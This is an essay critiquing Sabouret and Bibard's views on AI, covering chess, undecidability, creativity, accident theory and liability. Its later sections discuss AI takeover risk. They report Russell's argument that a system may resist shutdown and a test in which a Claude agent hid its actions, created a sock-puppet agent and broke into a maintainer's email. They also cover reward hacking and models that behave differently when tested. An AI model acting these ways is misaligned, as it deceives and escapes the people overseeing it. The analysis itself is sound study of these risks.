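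No computer will play chess by checking every possible game, so Sabouret is right that AI has to approximate. But people can't check every game either. A chess program looks a limited number of moves ahead, drops lines of play that a competent opponent would refute, and scores each remaining position. To win, it only has to approximate better than its opponent. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and the best programs have since become far stronger than any human player.

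John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought chess programs had reached grandmaster level by "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding", a remark quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Artificial Intelligence*. The remark fits Sabouret's contrast between calculating and thinking, but it fits newer programs less well. In 2017 AlphaZero beat Stockfish, the leading conventional program of the time, while examining only about a thousandth as many positions per second. It had learned which moves were worth considering, which is much of what people mean by understanding chess.

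Sabouret told Altissia that the scientific difficulty of AI lies in finding acceptable results for problems where an exact answer is mathematically impossible. This conflates two kinds of limit. Chess has an exact answer, since with perfect play each position is a win for one side or a draw, but finding that answer for the opening position takes too much computation. An undecidable problem is one that no algorithm could solve even with unlimited time and memory.

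The best-known case is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a program H always gave the correct answer. A programmer could then write another program, D, that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when it receives its own text as input. If H answers "stops", D runs forever, and if H answers "runs forever", D stops. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H answered. H is wrong about D, so no program can always give the correct answer.

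The proof is sound, but it only rules out a single method that works for *every* program. Software can still settle many individual cases. To show that undecidability separates people from machines, Sabouret would have to show that people can do better. The philosopher J. R. Lucas tried to show this in 1961, using a related theorem by Kurt Gödel. Any consistent system of formal rules that covers basic arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved, and Lucas argued that a human mathematician can see that the statement is true. But the mathematician must first establish that the rules are consistent, and nobody knows how to do that for a system as complicated as a human mind.

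### ChatGPT and new ideas

Sabouret describes ChatGPT as a program that can answer any question faster than a person, write faultless job applications and talk about any subject in any language. But he doubts its originality. According to Mermet, Sabouret's essay with Bibard argues that AI does not create, and that companies need people to find solutions to new problems.

In Mermet's experiment, ChatGPT's guess at the contents of the essay did not match the book's plan. Sabouret called this further proof that humans can go beyond a given framework while the machine remains confined to the past. Bibard thought the reply was made up of statistically likely words and made no sense as a description of their book.

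The test does not support that conclusion. A person who had not read the book and knew only its title and the authors' professions would also have had to guess. Mermet's prompt said that the two men "decide to write" a book together and asked ChatGPT to "propose" a summary, which reads like an invitation to invent one. For a fair comparison, Mermet would have had to give the same prompt to several philosophers or booksellers. He also printed only his own summary of the reply, so readers can't tell whether ChatGPT warned that it was guessing.

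Mathematics is a better test of whether AI can go beyond the past, because an open problem has no known solution to repeat. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that this number grows hardly faster than n, staying below n^(1+ε) for any positive ε once n is large enough. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

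By July, work with the AI model Fable had produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem about when one transformation built from polynomials can undo another. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is very quick to check but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. As with chess, the program did not need to try every possibility.

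These results are very hard to reconcile with the idea that AI does not create, unless "create" means something only a person can do. Sabouret could reply that the models learned from existing mathematics and that people chose the problems, but both points are also true of human mathematicians. Andrew Wiles learned from earlier work and did not pose Fermat's Last Theorem, yet few people would say his proof was confined to the past.

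## Whether machines could take control, and who answers for them

Early in his first chapter, Sabouret mentions the risk that machines will turn people into slaves raised on cattle farms, and suggests that readers find out what AI is before they debate it. In the introduction, he says that AI has no secret plan to enslave humanity. He calls it a formidable engine for changing the world, but still a tool, which people must learn to master and protect from misuse.

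Sabouret says that the first looms met with both alarm and enthusiasm, and that the truth turned out to lie somewhere between the two. He dates these looms to the Renaissance, although people had by then been weaving on looms for thousands of years. He may be thinking of the ribbon loom of the late sixteenth century, which wove several ribbons at once. A number of European towns banned it to protect weavers' livelihoods. The comparison is reasonable as a comment on jobs, but we can learn little from it about control, because the weavers feared for their wages and had no reason to think that a loom might resist being stopped.

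The comparison between AlphaGo and a car that outruns Usain Bolt has a similar weakness. It is a good answer to wounded pride, but people control cars by thinking, and a faster car doesn't weaken their ability to think. Sabouret himself writes that AlphaGo beat people at strategic thinking, their favourite ground. A machine that plans better than people has an advantage in the skill they would need to control it.

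### What Sabouret and Bibard fear instead

When Altissia asked Sabouret in 2023 whether people should fear AI, he answered that a tool is neither good nor bad, so people should fear the misuse of AI and not AI itself. He gave the example of a program that makes decisions from medical images. It could advise a doctor on a diagnosis or trigger an operation automatically, even without the patient's consent. He called the first use intelligent and the second alienating. He also worried about the energy and natural resources that some methods consume.

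Bibard also argues, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, that the problem lies in how people use technology and "how we dream of using it". He told Mermet that enthusiasm for technology and hostility to it are equally absurd, because technologies neither solve nor threaten anything on their own.

Their essay's opening example, software that replaces advisers but handles only standard cases, fits this view less well than it seems to. As Mermet summarises the argument, companies install the software only to cut costs. A customer with an unusual problem gets no help, however well they use it. The fault lies in the company's aims, which it built into the software. People are still to blame, as Sabouret and Bibard would say, but the software is not neutral by the time it reaches the customer.

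On jobs, they argue that people have always developed technology to lighten or remove tedious tasks, and that AI is no exception. Sabouret, for instance, would like help marking final exams, which he finds repetitive. But the companies in the opening example are not trying to relieve their advisers of tedious work. Whether automation helps workers depends on who decides to introduce it and who keeps the savings, and the history of technology does not settle either question.

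Sabouret and Bibard also think that people who do not understand AI will misuse it, so they call for education at every level, which should be political first of all and continue throughout school. They use Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners mistake shadows on a wall for reality, to explain why it is easier to teach people early than to talk them out of a mistake later. In CentraleSupélec's *Academic Writing Center Podcast Episode 1*, however, Sabouret said that young people adapt to AI tools very well and that older people find it harder to change their habits. Such education should reduce careless use, but it can do much less about behaviour that surprises the engineers who built the system.

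### Whether people can prevent the accidents

The essay's argument for keeping people involved in decisions draws on a dispute between two American scholars of organisations, Charles Perrow and Karl Weick. Perrow developed his theory of "normal accidents" after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979. He used "interactive complexity" to mean that a system's parts affect one another in unforeseen ways, and "tight coupling" to mean that one failure sets off the next too quickly for anyone to step in. Perrow thought serious accidents were inevitable in systems with both properties. Adding safety devices may make matters worse, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

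Weick and like-minded researchers pointed to organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers. Their staff worry constantly about failure, distrust simple explanations, watch operations closely and defer to whoever knows the work best, and in a crisis they may ignore a foolish rule.

Sabouret told Mermet that he was particularly interested in Bibard's thinking on this subject. Bibard holds that some catastrophes are inevitable, but that human beings, though fallible, can adapt and recover. Sabouret considers this combination of weakness and adaptability crucial to the difference between people and AI. Bibard draws on Perrow for the idea that catastrophes are inevitable and on Weick for the idea that people can recover.

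The Three Mile Island accident weakens the idea that a human presence provides a safeguard. A valve had stuck open, but an indicator light led the operators to believe it had closed, and they cut back the emergency cooling water. They were trained and able to act, but they made the accident worse because they misunderstood what was happening.

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that Perrow's and Weick's camps both misclassified their examples. Perrow put nuclear weapons and aircraft among the most accident-prone systems, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash. Perrow conceded that he might have judged some systems' complexity partly by how often they failed. Weick's camp treated air traffic control as a tightly coupled system that careful people keep safe. Leveson and colleagues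 reply that engineers deliberately made it loosely coupled by dividing the airspace into sectors and leaving enough distance between aircraft for controllers to correct a mistake.

This makes the question what the design allows a person to do, rather than whether a person is present. Sabouret's medical example meets this test because a doctor who receives a recommendation has time to reject it. A person who approves hundreds of automated decisions an hour is also present but can hardly check any of them.

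Leveson and colleagues also describe how backups fail. The space shuttle *Challenger* had a second rubber seal in case the first one leaked. The first seal's failure led the second to fail too, and having a backup had made managers more willing to launch in cold weather. Developers who use one copy of an AI model to check another, as Sumner did when he moved Bun to Rust, take a similar risk, because two copies of a model may share the same blind spots.

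### Who answers for an AI program

According to Mermet, the essay demonstrates that it makes no sense to call an AI responsible. He does not give the steps of the argument, but Sabouret's account of programs suggests that a machine cannot answer for decisions because it makes none, which leaves people responsible.

It is less clear which people are responsible. The difficulty, according to a text published by Les Rencontres Économiques (2019), a French economics forum, is how to hold programmers responsible for results they had no way of knowing. Xavier Pavie, who like Bibard teaches at ESSEC, goes further in *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), an article for the newspaper *Les Echos*. He argues that modern AI systems can act so independently that nobody can assign clear human responsibility.

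"Impossible" is too strong, because the law does not always require foresight or fault. Since 1804, the French civil code has made owners liable for the damage their animals do, even if the animals have escaped. The European Union's revised product liability directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, covers software, including AI. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Legislators can therefore make a company liable without deciding whether its program made a choice.

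Sabouret is right that someone can be responsible for what a machine does even if the machine is not. But liability helps only after the harm is done, and only while courts can still enforce their judgments. It offers no protection against an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against people's wishes.

### Takeover without malice

Paul Christiano is among the most prominent of those people. He led research at OpenAI on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. On 9 November 2026 he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems would pursue goals and "call the shots", and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective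 as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks that many people would probably die, and that even if they did not, humanity would no longer govern itself.

This definition doesn't require a conscious machine or a secret plan to enslave anyone. The argument starts from how companies train AI models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that Christiano helped to invent, people rate a model's answers and the training adjusts the model to earn higher ratings. The answers people rate highly are usually helpful, but some only look right, and a more capable model can find more ways to produce those. Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'* that Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who hosted the lectures, made the general point that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are different things.

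Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without interruption. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee. It can't do so if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even if it doesn't fear death. A sufficiently capable system with the wrong goal might resist correction for the same reason. According to Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Christiano added in a later lecture that such a system could recruit human allies and exploit conflicts between governments, companies and the public.

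The weakest step in the argument is from a model that seeks high scores in training to one that pursues its own goal across many situations. A model might instead learn bad habits, each tied to a particular kind of task. These habits could do a lot of damage without amounting to an attempt to take power.

Christiano described a case that he considers a warning. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent (a program that carries out tasks over many steps) based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a website where programmers share software. When the code's maintainers obstructed it, the agent hid what it had done, created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user to support its request, and broke into a maintainer's email. Field's account does not include the agent's instructions, so it is hard to tell how far it departed from them. But it did deceive people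 who obstructed it, as the argument predicts, and it did not need to hate humanity to do so.

Christiano's probabilities are personal judgements. He put the chance of a takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). For the next three years, he said it was "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He has also given a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow a government will exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). This last figure is higher than 10% because AI with that power might still remain under control.

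Other experts have been more cautious. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded that AI systems still lacked the abilities needed to escape human control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. Experts disagreed widely about how likely this was. The report was written nine months before the lectures, and Christiano based part of his alarm on developments in the last three to six months.

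### The French argument over superintelligence

In France, the physician and essayist Laurent Alexandre, who co-wrote *IA, la présidentielle de la dernière chance* ("AI, the last-chance presidential election"), also expects AI to surpass people soon. He predicts that it will be more intelligent than almost every human being in 2027. He thinks that it could govern better than politicians do, but that giving it power would be extremely dangerous. He would forbid it to improve itself without supervision or to take decisions without human authorisation. Sabouret also wants people to keep the final decision, though he thinks AI is much less capable than Alexandre does.

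In *What is 'AI Anxiety'?*, the sociologist Antonio Casilli (2023) argues that AI producers often spread frightening stories because these make their technology seem almost magical and beyond human control. He traces a series of scares about work, including the 2013 Oxford study that became famous for estimating that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. Casilli objects that a job is more than a list of tasks, and that such forecasts ignore law, politics and social conflict. The study's claim was also more modest than its reputation, since it did not estimate how many jobs would disappear.

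Commercial motives are a good reason to examine a company's warnings carefully, but they don't show whether a warning is true. They also don't easily explain why Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

### AI agents that cheat

The first step of the takeover argument, which researchers call reward hacking, already happens in practice. An AI system gets a high score by exploiting the grading instead of doing the task as intended. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an early case. Researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets as they reappeared. It crashed, caught fire and never finished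 the race, but scored about 20% more than human players.

Field says today's systems are also learning to game their grading, and Christiano offered the Claude agent as an example. The boat did something its designers did not want, which can be explained without ill will. But this was far from a takeover, since the boat went in circles for points and did not try to acquire resources or avoid being switched off. The Claude agent came closer because it deceived people who stood in its way, though it did so to complete a challenge, not to gain power.

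A defender of Sabouret could answer that reward hacking comes from bad instructions. This reply is a reconstruction, but it fits what he told Altissia, that machines' results come from a calculation "programmed with a specific goal". The boat's designers wanted it to win the race but rewarded it for hitting targets, so it did what they had asked, and a better scoring rule would have fixed the problem.

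Bad instructions fully explain the boat's behaviour. But a badly specified goal is exactly what Christiano fears, so blaming the instructions concedes his premise. The reply also works best when someone has already spotted the mistake. Even then, engineers can't simply find the faulty line and correct it, because they don't write a trained model's behaviour by hand. Blaming the instructions is reassuring only if people can detect and fix the fault before it does serious harm.

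Sabouret expects people to master AI as they have mastered other tools, but Christiano doubts that they will keep up. The boat example gives Sabouret some support, since anyone watching could see that the boat was not racing. An answer that only looks right is harder to catch because it misleads the person rating it.

Tests may also become a poorer guide to how a system behaves. According to Gibbs, Christiano said in Toronto that AI systems can recognise when someone is testing them and already adjust to what the evaluator appears to want. The vigilance Weick admired depends on staff seeing small failures early, and a system that behaves well only under test would hide those failures from them. Christiano expects better grading and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. After that, according to Patel, he thinks no single current method has better than even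 odds of keeping a superintelligence under control, and he hopes AI systems will find the solution themselves. People would then have to judge that solution while relying on the systems they were trying to control.
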